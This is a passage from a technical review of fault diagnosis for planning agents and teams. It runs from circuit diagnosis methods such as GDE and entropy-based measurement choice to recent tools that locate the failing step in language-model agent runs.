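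The program had expected taking the pawn to be worth more than blocking any threat on the board. It believed the rook was not threatened because it had detected no threat. The fault could lie in its threat rules, which might not cover this kind of attack, or in its focus rules, which might have made it look in the wrong place. To decide between them, the program reruns all its threat rules without the focus rules. If it detects the attack, the focus rules are at fault, and otherwise the threat rules are. It does detect the attack, so it writes a new focus rule. Collins and colleagues report that the program no longer falls for discovered attacks, whichever pieces and squares are involved.

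This experiment resembles the counterfactual test because it changes where the program looks while keeping the position and the threat rules the same. It is also easy to run, since the program can return to the same position and rerun its rules. It shows that the program would have detected the threat, but not that it would have saved the rook.

Collins and colleagues sum up their approach as "debug the planner, not just the plan". Correcting one plan helps when that plan comes up again, but improving how the planner notices threats helps every plan that involves watching for them.

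### Which action failed, and what lay behind it?

A chess program that moves its knight to a square will find the knight there, but most actions outside chess can fail. De Jonge, Roos and Witteveen (2008), in *Primary and secondary diagnosis of multi-agent plan execution*, point out that Birnbaum and colleagues do not treat the actions in a plan as a separate source of errors. De Jonge and colleagues include this source in their own method, which treats a plan as a kind of circuit. The actions are the components, and the wires are the facts that one action changes and another relies on.

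Each action is normal, abnormal in some unknown way, or subject to a specific fault. The agent does not have to watch every action. It needs only a partial observation π from one time and another, π′, from a later time. A proposed explanation κ is a set of events of the form (v, d, t), meaning that the variable v took the value d at time t. The variable might describe an action, an agent, a piece of equipment or something in the environment. The agent starts from π and predicts the course of the plan, assuming that everything is normal apart from the events in κ. Call the result π′(κ). Then κ is a diagnosis if

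π′ ≈ π′(κ),

which means that there is no variable for which the observation and the prediction give different values. Either may leave some values unknown.

De Jonge and colleagues give the example of a passenger who flies from New York to Amsterdam and whose suitcase does not arrive. The plan for the suitcase has eight steps, from labelling it to taking it to the arrivals belt, and a failure of any one of them would explain the loss. If other passengers on the flight have received their luggage, only three possible causes remain: labelling the suitcase, taking it to the sorting area, and sorting it. But this reasoning assumes that a step such as loading the aircraft succeeds or fails for all the luggage together. De Jonge and colleagues mention that staff may forget to load one piece, in which case the arrival of the other luggage would not show that this suitcase was loaded.

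The suitcase then turns up in Amman. Amman's code is AMM and Amsterdam's is AMS, so the sorting step probably sent it to the wrong aircraft. This is a primary diagnosis, which identifies the action that failed. A secondary diagnosis identifies the agent, equipment or environmental change that caused the failure. Here the cause might be a sensor in the sorting machine that reads S as M.

De Jonge, Roos and Witteveen's *Diagnosis of multi-agent plan execution* gives an example involving a false belief. A pilot's plan includes lowering the landing gear, but the aircraft lands on its belly. The primary diagnosis is that lowering the gear failed and the gear was not locked. The secondary diagnosis may be that a faulty sensor showed the gear as already down and locked, so the pilot believed the action had succeeded. Someone who stopped at the primary diagnosis might replace working landing gear.

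The pilot's false belief contributed to the crash landing, but it was reasonable given that sensor. De Jonge and colleagues add that the agent responsible could be the pilot, the maintenance agent, or the airline that cut the maintenance budget. In their method, whoever writes the model makes that choice by defining a function that assigns each possible fault to a responsible agent.

### Why failures come in groups

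According to de Jonge and colleagues, the reason to prefer an explanation with fewer failed actions is that it is more probable if failures are rare, about equally likely and independent. But actions that share equipment do not fail independently. If an airport's sorting machine misreads S as M, it will send many suitcases to the wrong place. A primary diagnosis counts each one as a separate failure, while a secondary diagnosis explains them all with one event, the sensor fault. If the secondary diagnosis is right, luggage for Malargüe (LGS) will also go to Laiagam (LGM), so the airport can check the diagnosis and stop using the machine.

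A single false belief, like a fault in a shared piece of equipment, can cause many failures. If the courier is wrong about leg B, every delivery that uses leg B may be late. Counting late deliveries would make this one error look like many separate failures.

Usually nobody observed the events in a secondary diagnosis. An engine may break or the weather may change without any action in the plan causing it. To rule out absurd explanations, the model specifies which changes are possible. For example, an engine can go from normal to overheated to broken, but a broken engine can't become normal again without a repair. Observations often don't show when an event occurred, so the method usually dates it to the first action it affected. An agent that explains a failure this way can keep its general knowledge. The driver who met a new barrier at ten o'clock was right about how roads work and only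 needed to learn that something had happened since nine.

De Jonge and colleagues also prove that finding a plan diagnosis with the fewest faults is NP-hard. They also show that if actions, agents and equipment can only be "normal" or "abnormal", a program can quickly find a diagnosis that contains no unnecessary faults and still predicts as much as possible. Adding specific faults, such as "reads S as M", makes the problem NP-hard again, but a diagnosis needs them to be informative. When an action is merely "abnormal", its results are unknown, so they cannot contradict anything, and the diagnosis removes the mismatch without explaining why the suitcase is in Amman.

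The method assumes that the agent carried out the plan as written, so it cannot detect that the agent skipped a step, repeated one or swapped two. It also cannot diagnose violations of time limits, so it does not cover the courier's late parcel.

### Diagnosing a disagreement

So far, the diagnostician has had a model it could trust, at least in part. An agent whose own beliefs are in doubt may not have one, but if it works in a team, it can compare its beliefs with those of its teammates, an approach called social diagnosis.

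Kaminka and Tambe (2000), in *Robust Agent Teams via Socially-Attentive Monitoring*, describe a failure in a battlefield simulation. Three programs, each piloting a helicopter, were to fly to a way-point, where the two attackers would land and the scout would fly ahead to look for the enemy. One attacker's sensor failed to register the way-point, so it flew on with the scout while the other attacker landed. In dozens of such failures, none of the agents noticed that anything was wrong. Human observers usually noticed quickly, because the helicopters were obviously not acting together.

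Kaminka and Tambe's method starts from the conditions under which an agent begins and ends each plan. Suppose that the attacker with the faulty sensor is doing the diagnosis. It is still following the flight plan, which it would have ended if it had reached the way-point, seen the enemy or received an order to halt. So its own beliefs are

B₁ = {not at way-point, no enemy seen, no order to halt}.

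It sees that the other attacker has landed, and infers that its teammate has started the plan to wait at the way-point. An agent starts that plan only if it believes that it has reached the way-point, and ends it when the scout calls. The other attacker's beliefs therefore include

B₂ = {at way-point, no call from the scout}.

The diagnosis is that the two sets contradict each other about the way-point. The attacker can now adopt its teammate's belief or discuss the contradiction with the teammate.

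Kalech and Kaminka, in *On the Design of Social Diagnosis Algorithms for Multi-Agent Teams*, give the general rule for inferring an agent's beliefs from its behaviour. When an agent switches from one behaviour to another, it believes that the conditions for ending the old one and starting the new one are true, and that the conditions for ending the new one are not yet true. An observer can apply this rule without any messages from the agent, but only if it recognizes the behaviour correctly.

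In Kaminka and Tambe's experiments, diagnosis failed whenever the program misidentified a teammate's plan, even if detection succeeded. In one scenario, a scout has found the enemy and radios the attackers to join it. Kaminka and Tambe tried every combination of failures, and three led to disagreement. The scout detected all three but diagnosed only two. In the third, neither attacker had received the message, so both stayed where they were. They could have been waiting for the scout, or headquarters could have ordered them to halt. The scout's program chose between these explanations at random and chose wrongly. It correctly detected that the attackers were not following the scout's plan, but attributed the wrong beliefs to them.

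The way-point scenario was harder. Up to four combinations of plans fitted what an attacker could see, and the program chose the one in which the three agents agreed most. Using this method, the attacker missed two of the six disagreements. The scout used the same method and caught all six, because an attacker in flight looks different from one that has landed, whereas the scout flies ahead under either plan.

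### Who is right?

A contradiction between two beliefs shows that at least one is false, but not which one. *On the Design of Coordination Diagnosis Algorithms for Teams of Situated Agents* (Kalech and Kaminka, 2007) illustrates this with four robots carrying a table. One suddenly puts its side down because it believes they have arrived, while the others believe they have not. The diagnosis consists of these conflicting beliefs, so the robots still have to find out whether they have arrived.

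*Coordination Diagnostic Algorithms for Teams of Situated Agents* (Kalech and Kaminka, 2008) suggests that the more teammates contradict an agent, the more likely that agent is to be wrong. This is reasonable if the agents make mistakes independently, but Kaminka and Tambe's scenarios include a case where it gives the wrong answer. Both attackers fail to see the way-point, but the scout sees it. Two agents contradict the scout and only one contradicts each attacker, so counting contradictions would wrongly blame the scout.

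Social diagnosis also cannot detect mistakes that the whole team shares. If all three helicopters miss the way-point, they do not disagree, so the method finds no failure.

Kalech and Kaminka also studied disagreements between actions, in *Towards Model-Based Diagnosis of Coordination Failures* (2005). Their model states which actions two agents must take together and which they must not. If a pair of agents breaks one of these constraints, at least one of the two is abnormal, so the pair is a conflict set. In an example with six agents, A1 to A6, the resulting diagnoses are {A1, A2}, {A1, A3, A5} and {A2, A4, A6}. No change in the actions of the agents in the smallest diagnosis alone would satisfy all the constraints, whereas changing the actions of all the agents in either of the larger ones would. Kalech and Kaminka therefore also define a stricter kind of diagnosis, which must identify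 agents whose actions could be changed to restore coordination.

### What it costs to ask

An agent that cannot tell what its teammates believe can ask them. The simplest method is for every teammate to report its relevant beliefs. The diagnosing agent can instead infer from their behaviour what they might believe, then ask only the questions that distinguish between the possibilities. Kalech and Kaminka found that in simulated helicopter teams of fewer than 20 agents, full reporting took about 70 messages and selective questioning about 30. With 150 agents, they took 460 and 160.

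The selective method sends fewer messages but needs more computation. If an agent starts a behaviour whenever p or q is true, an observer has to consider that the agent may believe both, only p, or only q. In general, the number of possibilities grows exponentially with the number of beliefs. Kalech and Kaminka reduced the work by dividing the team into groups with the same role and behaviour and questioning one member of each. This made the computing time grow much more slowly in large teams. The grouping assumes that agents with the same role and behaviour hold the same beliefs, which is false if one agent stopped because of p and another because of q. Kalech and Kaminka expected such cases to be rare, and none occurred in their experiments.

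Kalech and Kaminka compared four ways of organizing the diagnosis in 2,372 simulated disagreements within teams of two to ten agents. Having a single agent do the diagnosis greatly reduced the number of messages, while computing time depended mainly on how much the agents reasoned about each other.

These experiments measured messages and computing time. They did not test whether agents can report their beliefs accurately, because Kalech and Kaminka assume that communication works during diagnosis and that agents tell the truth.

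### What people have to write down first

All these methods rely on models that people have written by hand.

| Method | What people write in advance | What it identifies | How far researchers tested it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-model (Birnbaum and colleagues; Collins and colleagues) | How the program detects threats and schedules its moves | False beliefs about the program's own planning | A working chess program, with examples but no accuracy figures |
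| Plan diagnosis (de Jonge and colleagues) | What each action needs and changes, and which faults are possible | Failed actions, then the agents, equipment or outside events behind them | Proofs and a worked example, with no experiments |
| Social diagnosis by observation (Kaminka and Tambe) | Every agent's plans and the conditions for starting and ending them | Conflicting beliefs | All 13 variants of two helicopter scenarios |
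| Social diagnosis by communication (Kalech and Kaminka) | The same, plus every agent's role | Conflicting beliefs | Simulated teams of up to 150 agents |

Plan diagnosis can also identify false beliefs if the model lists an agent's possible beliefs the way it lists a machine's possible faults. However, De Jonge and colleagues note that the modeller cannot always mark the faulty beliefs in advance. A broken sensor is always a fault, but whether a belief is a fault may depend on the situation. For example, the belief that the landing gear is down may be true on one flight but dangerously false on another.

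Kaminka and Tambe found the helicopters' failures hard to anticipate because the agents could get into a huge number of states. Their method, social diagnosis, doesn't require a list of faults. It uses only information about how each plan begins and ends and which plans the team should share, so it can detect a disagreement that nobody foresaw.

The handwritten models also make it easier to diagnose failures faithfully. The chess program traces a failure through a record of how it derived its expectations, so its explanation is faithful if its self-model matches how it plans. Its designers wrote both the self-model and the planner and could make them match, which nobody has done for a language model.

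## How can an agent choose between explanations that all fit?

Model-based diagnosis usually produces a list of diagnoses, like the four for the courier's late delivery. The list can be very long because a few conflict sets can combine into many hitting sets. *Interactive ontology debugging* (Shchekotykhin, Friedrich and colleagues, 2011) shows this with ontologies, which are collections of logical statements, or axioms, that define the terms of a subject. A wrong axiom is much like a false belief. One ontology about transportation had 1,300 axioms and only nine conflict sets, but those nine produced 1,782 minimal diagnoses, each containing six to nine axioms.

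If several explanations all fit the observations, an agent cannot choose between them by checking consistency alone. It also needs a preference for fewer faults, estimates of how likely each belief is to be false, knowledge of how things go wrong, or new observations.

### Fewer faults and prior probabilities

The simplest rule is to prefer the diagnosis with the fewest false beliefs, which for the courier means {a} or {k1}. Whether this rule is justified depends on each belief's prior probability of being false, which is how likely the courier thought the belief was to be false before the late delivery. Suppose this probability is 0.1 for each of the five beliefs, independently of the others. Then the probability that only a is false is 0.1 × 0.9⁴, which is nine times the probability that only b and c are false, 0.1² × 0.9³. If the courier considers only its four minimal diagnoses, {a} and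 {k1} each have a probability of 45%, and {b, c} and {b, k2} each have a probability of 5%.

These figures don't account for how well each diagnosis fits the exact times. The diagnosis {b, c} requires leg C to be faster by exactly as much as leg B is slower, an unlikely coincidence, so 5% is too high. GDE can correct for this by treating every possible value of a measurement as equally likely when a candidate doesn't predict a particular one. De Kleer and Williams call that estimate suspect, and found that omitting the correction rarely affects how many measurements GDE needs.

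If beliefs are independent, adding a belief to a diagnosis multiplies the diagnosis's probability by p/(1 − p), where p is the probability that the belief is false. For p = 0.1 this factor is one ninth, but for p = 0.5 it is 1, so an extra false belief does not make the diagnosis less likely. If b and c each had p = 0.5 and the other beliefs stayed at 0.1, {b, c} would get 75% and the other three diagnoses about 8% each. Counting faults therefore misleads an agent when some of its beliefs are much more likely to be false than others.

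Good priors are hard to find. Srinivas (2013), in *Modeling failure priors and persistence in model-based diagnosis*, writes that they are "almost never directly available", partly because they depend on how long a component has been in use. Manufacturers do often publish the mean time between failures, M. If the risk of failure is constant, a component has failed by time t with probability

1 − e^(−t/M).

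A logic gate with M = 100 hours has a 10% chance of having failed after 10 hours and a 59% chance after 90. Beliefs about a changing world similarly become more likely to be wrong as they get older, so the courier should trust a journey time from last week more than one from last year, although nobody publishes failure rates for beliefs.

### Knowing how things fail

An agent can also use knowledge of what errors usually look like. *Diagnosis with Behavioral Modes* (De Kleer and Williams, 1989) gives the example of three inverters in a row, each of which turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0. With an input of 0, the last one should output 1, but it outputs 0. Someone who doesn't know how inverters fail has to suspect all three equally, but if they know that inverters nearly always fail by sticking at 1, they will suspect the middle one, because it is the only one that should have output 0.

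Such knowledge misleads when something fails in a way that nobody listed. When earlier programs encountered an unforeseen fault, they either made useless measurements or stopped without a diagnosis. De Kleer and Williams therefore gave every component an "unknown" mode, which has a low probability but makes no predictions and so never conflicts with the evidence. The courier needs something similar, because if a new bypass had shortened leg C, the assumption that legs are never faster than it believes would mislead it.

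### Which check should come first?

The courier can also go and look. To choose what to measure, GDE uses entropy, a measure of how uncertain the agent is about which diagnosis is right. If diagnosis i has probability pᵢ, the entropy is

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ.

Entropy is zero when one diagnosis is certain and highest when all are equally probable. It is measured in bits and is roughly the average number of well-chosen yes-or-no questions the agent still needs to ask. Four equally probable diagnoses have an entropy of 2 bits, and the courier's four have 1.47 bits.

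GDE considers each possible measurement x and works out the entropy that would remain after each possible result v. It then averages these, weighting each by the probability of the result:

Hₑ(x) = Σ p(x = v) H(x = v).

The rule of minimum expected entropy is to make the measurement with the smallest Hₑ. The table shows how many minutes each leg would take under each of the courier's diagnoses.

| Diagnosis | Probability | Leg A | Leg B | Leg C |
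|---|---|---|---|---|
| {a} | 45% | 9 | 6 | 6 |
| {k1} | 45% | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| {b, c} | 5% | 6 | 9 | 3 |
| {b, k2} | 5% | 6 | 9 | 6 |
| **Expected entropy after timing the leg** | | 0.48 bits | 1.00 bits | 1.18 bits |

If the courier times leg A, there is a 45% chance that it takes 9 minutes, which leaves {a} as the only diagnosis and an entropy of zero. Otherwise three diagnoses remain, with probabilities of 82%, 9% and 9% and an entropy of 0.87 bits. The expected entropy after timing leg A is therefore 0.55 × 0.87 = 0.48 bits. Timing leg B is less useful, even though both routes use it, because the result would be the same under {a} and {k1}, which together have 90% of the probability.

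So the courier should time leg A first. If leg A takes 6 minutes, the courier should time leg B next, and it needs to time leg C only if leg B takes 9 minutes. This takes 1.65 timings on average. If the courier instead worked in the order C, B, A and stopped once only one diagnosis was left, it would need an average of 2.85.

GDE looks only one measurement ahead. Planning the whole sequence would be better in principle, but finding the best plan is NP-complete, as Rodler, Schmid and Schekotihin (2017) point out in *A Generally Applicable, Highly Scalable Measurement Computation and Optimization Approach*. They add that looking one step ahead often gives reasonable results and sometimes nearly optimal ones. GDE's rule also assumes that all measurements take the same effort and that measuring something does not change it. Rodler and colleagues relax the first assumption by choosing, from the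 most informative measurements, the one that takes the least effort.

### How many checks does this save?

Choosing measurements carefully can greatly reduce the number needed. In *Sequential Diagnosis by Abstraction*, Siddiqi and Huang (2011) used a rule that picks the logic gate most likely to be broken, then measures the wire of that gate with the most uncertain value. In a circuit of 160 gates with one fault, their rule took 6.7 measurements on average, compared with 92.3 when wires were measured in random order. In a circuit of 546 gates with five faults, the averages were 19.3 and 437.4.

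Random order is easy to beat, so a harder comparison was with a rule that measures the most uncertain wire in the whole circuit, without considering which gates are likely to be broken. This rule took 203.9 measurements in the larger circuit, ten times as many as the full rule. Siddiqi and Huang think this is because the possible diagnoses include a huge number of unlikely ones, which distort the estimate of what a measurement will reveal. On circuits of 13 to 17 gates, which were small enough for the version of GDE they had, their program and GDE needed about the same number of measurements.

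With an ontology, a measurement is a question to an expert, such as whether a statement should follow from the axioms. Shchekotykhin and colleagues compared the entropy rule with one that tries to eliminate half of the diagnoses with each question, regardless of their probabilities. The entropy rule needed up to 60% fewer questions. Rodler and Schmid (2018), in *Evaluating Active Learning Heuristics for Sequential Diagnosis*, tested seven rules and random choice on four faulty knowledge bases. For one of these, the transportation ontology, the eight methods took an average of 12 questions to narrow 1,782 diagnoses to one.

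The two groups disagree about what happens when the priors are bad. Shchekotykhin and colleagues gave the true diagnosis a low prior and found that halving needed about one question fewer than the entropy rule in short sessions. In sessions of more than ten questions, the entropy rule did better because the answers gradually corrected the probabilities. Rodler and Schmid found that with misleading probabilities, choosing questions at random was often best, and that the worst rule could need more than three times as many questions as the best.

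The results probably differ because the two experiments simulated bad priors differently. In the earlier experiment, only the initial estimates were wrong, and the program could stop once one diagnosis was well ahead. In the later one, each answer tended to go against the current probabilities, and the session continued until one diagnosis was left. An agent can apparently recover from wrong initial estimates, but not from a model that keeps predicting the wrong answers. *RIO* (2013) also reports that the quality of the priors affected how well the entropy and halving rules performed. As a compromise, it chooses the most informative question among those sure to eliminate some minimum number of diagnoses, and adjusts that minimum according to how well the session is going.

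### Beliefs from the same source

The courier's figures so far come from multiplying the probabilities of separate errors, which is valid only if the errors are independent. De Kleer and Williams assume independence in both of their papers, although they admit in the later one that this is sometimes unfounded. They say GDE could handle dependent faults, but only with much more data. The assumption is especially doubtful for beliefs, because an agent often takes many of them from one document or informant.

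Suppose that b and c come from the same old map. Each is still false with probability 0.1, but they are now both false with probability 0.08, where independence would give 0.01. It follows that b alone is false with probability 0.02 and that neither is false with probability 0.88. The other three beliefs are as before, so the prior probabilities are:

- {a}: 0.1 × 0.9² × 0.88 = 0.0713, and the same for {k1}
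- {b, c}: 0.08 × 0.9³ = 0.0583
- {b, k2}: 0.02 × 0.1 × 0.9² = 0.0016

Dividing each by their total gives 35% for {a}, 35% for {k1}, 29% for {b, c} and 1% for {b, k2}. The probability of {b, c} has risen from 5% to 29%, although neither belief has become less reliable and the courier has observed nothing new. If the courier always blames just one belief, it should now expect to be wrong at least 30% of the time, up from 10%. Leg A is still the best leg to time, but only by a small margin. Timing it gives an expected entropy of 0.70 bits, compared with 0.76 for leg B and 0.77 for leg C.

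If b and c could only be false together, they would amount to a single belief, that the map is up to date, so {b, c} would be just as probable as {a}. One remedy is therefore to include the map's reliability as a separate belief. De Jonge and colleagues did much the same when they traced many lost suitcases to one faulty sensor. For this to work, the agent has to remember where its beliefs came from.

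### Errors that hide each other

Two errors can also cancel out, as b and c would on route 2. De Kleer and Williams tested GDE on such a case, using the circuit of multipliers and adders that matches the courier's problem. The middle multiplier gave 4 instead of 6, and the second adder added 2 too much, so the second adder's output was correct. In the courier's terms, the true diagnosis was {b, k2}.

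Each component had a 1% prior probability of being faulty. After measuring both of the circuit's outputs, GDE gave a probability of 48% each to the first multiplier and the first adder, which correspond to a and k1. It then found that the first multiplier's output was correct, and the first adder's probability rose to 94%. But the first adder was working. GDE needed two more measurements to identify the right pair, to which it gave a probability of 97%.

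De Kleer and Williams suggest that diagnosis can stop when a candidate's probability approaches a threshold such as 90%. With that threshold, GDE would have stopped at a wrong answer to which it had given a probability of 94%. That probability could still have been correct, because they chose an unusual fault for the example and 94% leaves a 6% chance of being wrong. They recommend a higher threshold when a wrong diagnosis would have serious consequences.

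Two faults can compensate for each other and produce no symptom. Srinivas describes a circuit in which two broken gates together give the same output as two working ones. If the output is correct, the probability that both gates are broken is 0.4% after 10 hours of use and 39% after 90 hours. At the repair costs Srinivas assumes, the best decision after 90 hours is to replace both. Likewise, an agent's success is weak evidence that its old beliefs are correct if two errors could have produced the same result.

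### Beliefs that are only sometimes false

GDE assumes that a quantity keeps its value once someone has measured it, which rules out intermittent faults. Rodler and colleagues similarly assume that a faulty component behaves the same way throughout the diagnosis. But suppose leg B is slow only on market days. It could then have been slow when the courier drove route 1 and normal when it drove route 2. The conflict set {a, k1, c, k2} no longer follows, and {b} becomes a diagnosis by itself.

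Abreu and van Gemund (2009), in *Diagnosing Intermittent Faults Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation*, deal with this problem in software. They give each suspected line of code j a probability gⱼ that it behaves correctly in a run if it is faulty. If the faulty lines act independently, the probability that a run succeeds is the product of gⱼ for all the faulty lines it uses. Successful runs therefore make the lines they use less suspect but don't rule them out. If leg B is slow on half of all days, five journeys on separate days will still all be normal 3% of the time.

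The probability gⱼ that faulty line j behaves correctly in a run is usually unknown, so the program Barinel chooses the values that make the observed successes and failures most probable. If a single faulty line took part in four runs and three succeeded, Barinel estimates its gⱼ as 3/4. In one test, the compression program gzip had two faulty lines out of 5,680, and 12 of 210 test runs failed. A single healthy line had taken part in all 12 failures, so a method that assumed faulty lines always cause failures ranked it first. Barinel also took into account the 189 successful runs that included that line, and ranked the true pair first.

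Abreu and van Gemund also measured how much of a program a developer would inspect in vain when following each method's ranking. For a program called space, with five faults, the figure was 34.3% with the permanent-fault method and 7.4% with Barinel. Barinel did worse on another program, schedule2, at 34.9% compared with 28.9%. Almost every failed run of schedule2 used all the faulty lines, so those lines behaved like a single fault, which the permanent-fault method favours.

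### When no observation can decide

Sometimes two diagnoses predict the same result for every observation the agent can make. Diagnosability is whether the available observations can distinguish the possible faults. *A Note on Fault Diagnosis Algorithms* (2010) calls a system that produces a sequence of events undiagnosable if, however long it runs after a fault, an observer might see exactly what a run without the fault would have shown. *Active Fault Isolation for Discrete Event Systems* (2023) calls a system diagnosable if an observer can tell that a fault has occurred, and isolatable if the observer can also tell which type it was. The courier already knows that something is wrong, so its difficulty is isolating the fault.

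Suppose the courier can time only whole journeys on routes 1 and 2. Route 1 takes 15 minutes every time if leg A takes 9 minutes, and also if route 1 has a three-minute detour. Neither more deliveries nor better reasoning would separate {a} from {k1}, because when two diagnoses give every observation the same probability, the ratio between their own probabilities never changes. If the courier favours {a}, that preference comes from its prior.

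The right answer in such a case is the whole set, "either a or k1 is false", or a refusal to name one. If the program of Shchekotykhin and colleagues runs out of questions that could separate several highly probable diagnoses, it returns all of them. The courier could also look for a new kind of observation, such as timing leg A by itself.

It is not always worth finding out which of the two beliefs is false. To keep its promises on route 1, the courier only has to allow three more minutes in either case. It needs to know which belief is false only when it plans another route that uses leg A.

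## What changes when the agent is a language model?

The courier knew its five beliefs, could work out the journey times they implied, and could time a leg without slowing it down. De Kleer and Williams likewise assume that faults do not come and go and that measuring changes nothing. Their method also needs a list of the components that might fail, a model that derives predictions from them, and the probability of each failure. A language-model agent does not fully meet any of these requirements.

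### The requirements one by one

An engineer can list the components that might be faulty from a circuit diagram, but a language-model agent may never write down the belief that ruined its plan. In one of the 170 failed runs in *AgentRx* (Barke, Goyal and colleagues, 2026), an agent planned its next steps as though a PDF had downloaded when it had not. Anyone inferring such beliefs from a trajectory may miss some, as the courier could overlook its watch, and the diagnosis cannot include the beliefs they miss.

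GDE can use many kinds of program to make its predictions, but the program must record a justification for every inference, and those justifications alone must determine what it believes. An agent's written reasoning resembles such a record, but it may leave out reasons that produced the agent's action, or give reasons that played no part in it.

It can also be unclear what the agent should have done. Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026), in *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment*, point out that one request can have several equally acceptable answers. An adder that outputs 10 instead of 12 shows a symptom, but an agent that books the 9:40 train when a tester expected the 10:15 may have made a mistake or just chosen another good answer.

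The agent also lacks stable components, because it samples its actions at random. Huo and colleagues write that when a run fails, developers may be unable to tell whether the cause is a real defect, an unlucky sample, a condition in the environment or some mixture. Abreu and van Gemund's method for intermittent software faults suits this situation better than GDE, but it needs many runs.

Measuring the agent's beliefs is harder because any question put to it becomes part of the text from which it produces its next action. If someone asks whether it is sure that a file exists, it may check when it otherwise would not have. Its answer then describes a belief it formed after the question. Developers can avoid disturbing the run by copying it up to that point and questioning the copy, but the copy still writes a new answer rather than reading out a stored value.

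Reading an agent's log does not interfere with the agent, and it can be very informative. *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (Ge, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports that users of Anthropic's research agent complained that it missed readily available information. The developers could not tell whether the cause was its search queries, its choice of sources or its tools until they added tracing, which records what happens in each run.

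Failure rates from one setting may not hold in another. Barke and colleagues attributed 33% of the failures in a test with retail customers to incomplete information about what the user wanted. They attributed none to this cause for Magentic-One, a team of agents that browses the web and handles files. These figures are shares of failed runs, not probabilities that a given belief is false. The errors also aren't independent, because later steps build on earlier ones.

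### An experiment where the solver made no difference

Zhu and Chang (2026) originally built the project behind *When Are Aggregate Agent Traces Diagnosable?* around an exact program for finding minimum hitting sets. Their agent is a simulated hotel-pricing policy, not a language model. It chooses a price level from the time, the number of rooms left and the state of the market. They divided the policy into 24 components, each covering one range of these conditions, and planted faults in them.

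They compared the exact program with a greedy one, which takes a shortcut and can miss the best answer. The two programs chose the same components in all 12 development scenarios, and the choice was exactly right in nine. The tests that produced the evidence altered one component at a time and paired each alteration with a check on that same component, so a failed check gave a conflict set containing only the planted fault. Any method would then blame that component, just as any method would blame a if the courier were told that {a} was a conflict set. The problems had looked less trivial because more than half of the conflict sets had several members and the sets overlapped in every scenario.

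Zhu and Chang concluded that they had been studying the wrong stage, and then examined whether the records contained any evidence about a component. A policy that rarely encounters a busy market with few rooms left will produce few records of how it prices those rooms. They tested each component at three levels of demand, which made 72 cases. A case qualified if at least 14 of 15 batches of fault-free runs each contained at least 12 relevant observations, and only 55 cases did. A second test required enough observations in both the fault-free runs and the current runs, within the same batches. One of the 55 failed that test, and the program abstained on it.

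For the remaining 54 cases, they shifted the price by one level in some of a component's situations. The program's success depended more on how often the policy met the altered situations than on how many there were. When the altered situations made up about 15% of the component's normal traffic, the program detected none of the faults. At about 50% it detected roughly two thirds, and at about 95% it detected all of them. It raised no false alarms on the 20 components it could judge, although with so few, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 14%. The experiment tested only whether a fault was visible, not whether the program could locate it. Zhu and Chang leave open how the two solvers would compare on truly ambiguous evidence.

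In circuit diagnosis, conflict sets are calculated from a model of the circuit, and much of the difficulty is in combining them. Without a complete model, someone has to devise a check to find each conflict, and obtaining the conflicts becomes the hard part. A check narrow enough to identify the faulty belief leaves the solver nothing to do. If nobody thought of the right check, or the agent never entered the relevant situation, the solver has no conflict to combine. In AgentRx, the diagnostic tool that Barke and colleagues built, writing the checks takes about 81% of the budget.

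### What can serve as a conflict?

Researchers have tried several substitutes for a complete model. AgentRx checks a run against rules that a language model writes for that run. *Diagnosing with Insights* (Bi, Gao and colleagues, 2026) presents AgentScope, which applies the same ten rules to every run. *DCFA* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) and *BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, 2026) trace which steps relied on which. Hipler and colleagues combine diagnosis with runtime verification, in which a program checks a running system against a specification. In the table, accuracy is the share of failed runs in which a tool picks the step that the benchmark labels as the cause.

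| Tool | Input | Conflict it can detect | Output | Measured gain in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentRx, by Barke and colleagues | Failed run, tool descriptions, any written policy | A step breaks a rule or misreports a tool's output | Step, type of error, log of violations | Retail: 29.9% to 42.7%. Mixed tasks: 51.9% to 61.5%. Web and files: 32.6% to 34.1%. Cloud incidents: 80.2% to 81.7% |
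| AgentScope, by Bi and colleagues | Failed run | A step breaks a general rule, such as acting against its stated purpose | Step and type of error | With GPT-5.1, planted faults: 3.3% to 31.4%. Short natural failures: 25.4%, no change. Long ones: 24.1% to 22.4% |
| DCFA, by Wang, Wang and colleagues | Failed run and the correct answer | Correcting a step, in a simulation, brings the outcome closer to the correct answer | Step | Average of six models, short runs: 32.3% to 44.8%. Long runs: 16.7% to 20.7% |
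| BLADE, by Guo and colleagues | Failed run and task | A step misuses information from an earlier step | Step and responsible agent | 2.2 to 11.1 points above one direct question |
| Extended Lola, by Hipler and colleagues | Formal system description, observations over time | Components that cannot all be working | All minimal diagnoses, with times if wanted | None measured, and no tests on agents |

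Each AgentRx rule has a guard, which determines when it applies, and an assertion, which must then hold. In one example, an assistant looks up a product and reports that 11 T-shirt options are available. The rule compares this number with the count in the tool's response, and the two differ. Ordinary code checks rules like this one, and a language model checks those that need judgement. Another language model, the judge, then reads the log of violations and picks the step from which the run never recovered. The table compares the judge's results with and without the log. On the web and cloud tasks, the gains from the log were small, about the size of the variation between repeated trials.

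A real violation can still lead the judge to the wrong cause. In the run with the missing PDF, the checks pointed to a safety filter that blocked the agents at step 51. The judge attributed the failure to the filter, although the trouble had started with the false belief about the download.

AgentScope first has a language model rewrite each step in a standard form that includes its purpose, action and result. It then tests the rules, which Bi and colleagues call neural invariants because a language model judges whether they hold. AgentScope keeps every violation as a candidate, with its evidence, then chooses the one that best explains the failure. GDE also lists candidates, but AgentScope ends by naming a single step, which hides any remaining ambiguity.

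AgentScope's results differ sharply between benchmarks. With GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, it was nearly ten times as accurate as plain prompting on planted faults, but no better on the natural failures in Who&When, a collection that Zhang and colleagues labelled. With two other models, it gained 2 to 12 points on Who&When. Bi and colleagues point out that Who&When generally labels the first mistake, while AgentScope looks for the most consequential one. Another likely reason is that Bi and colleagues planted faults from the same ten categories that their rules cover, so the first benchmark partly measures whether the rules catch the errors they were written for. Zhu and Chang's probes had a similar flaw.

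### Which steps relied on which?

A justification structure would help in cases like the missing PDF because the agent could trace the blocked step back to the belief behind it. DCFA tries to reconstruct something similar by linking an earlier step to a later one if a language model judges that the earlier step was both necessary and sufficient for the later one. Taken strictly, the sufficiency condition excludes a very common kind of support, in which several beliefs are sufficient only in combination. For example, the courier's prediction of 12 minutes needs a, b and k1 together.

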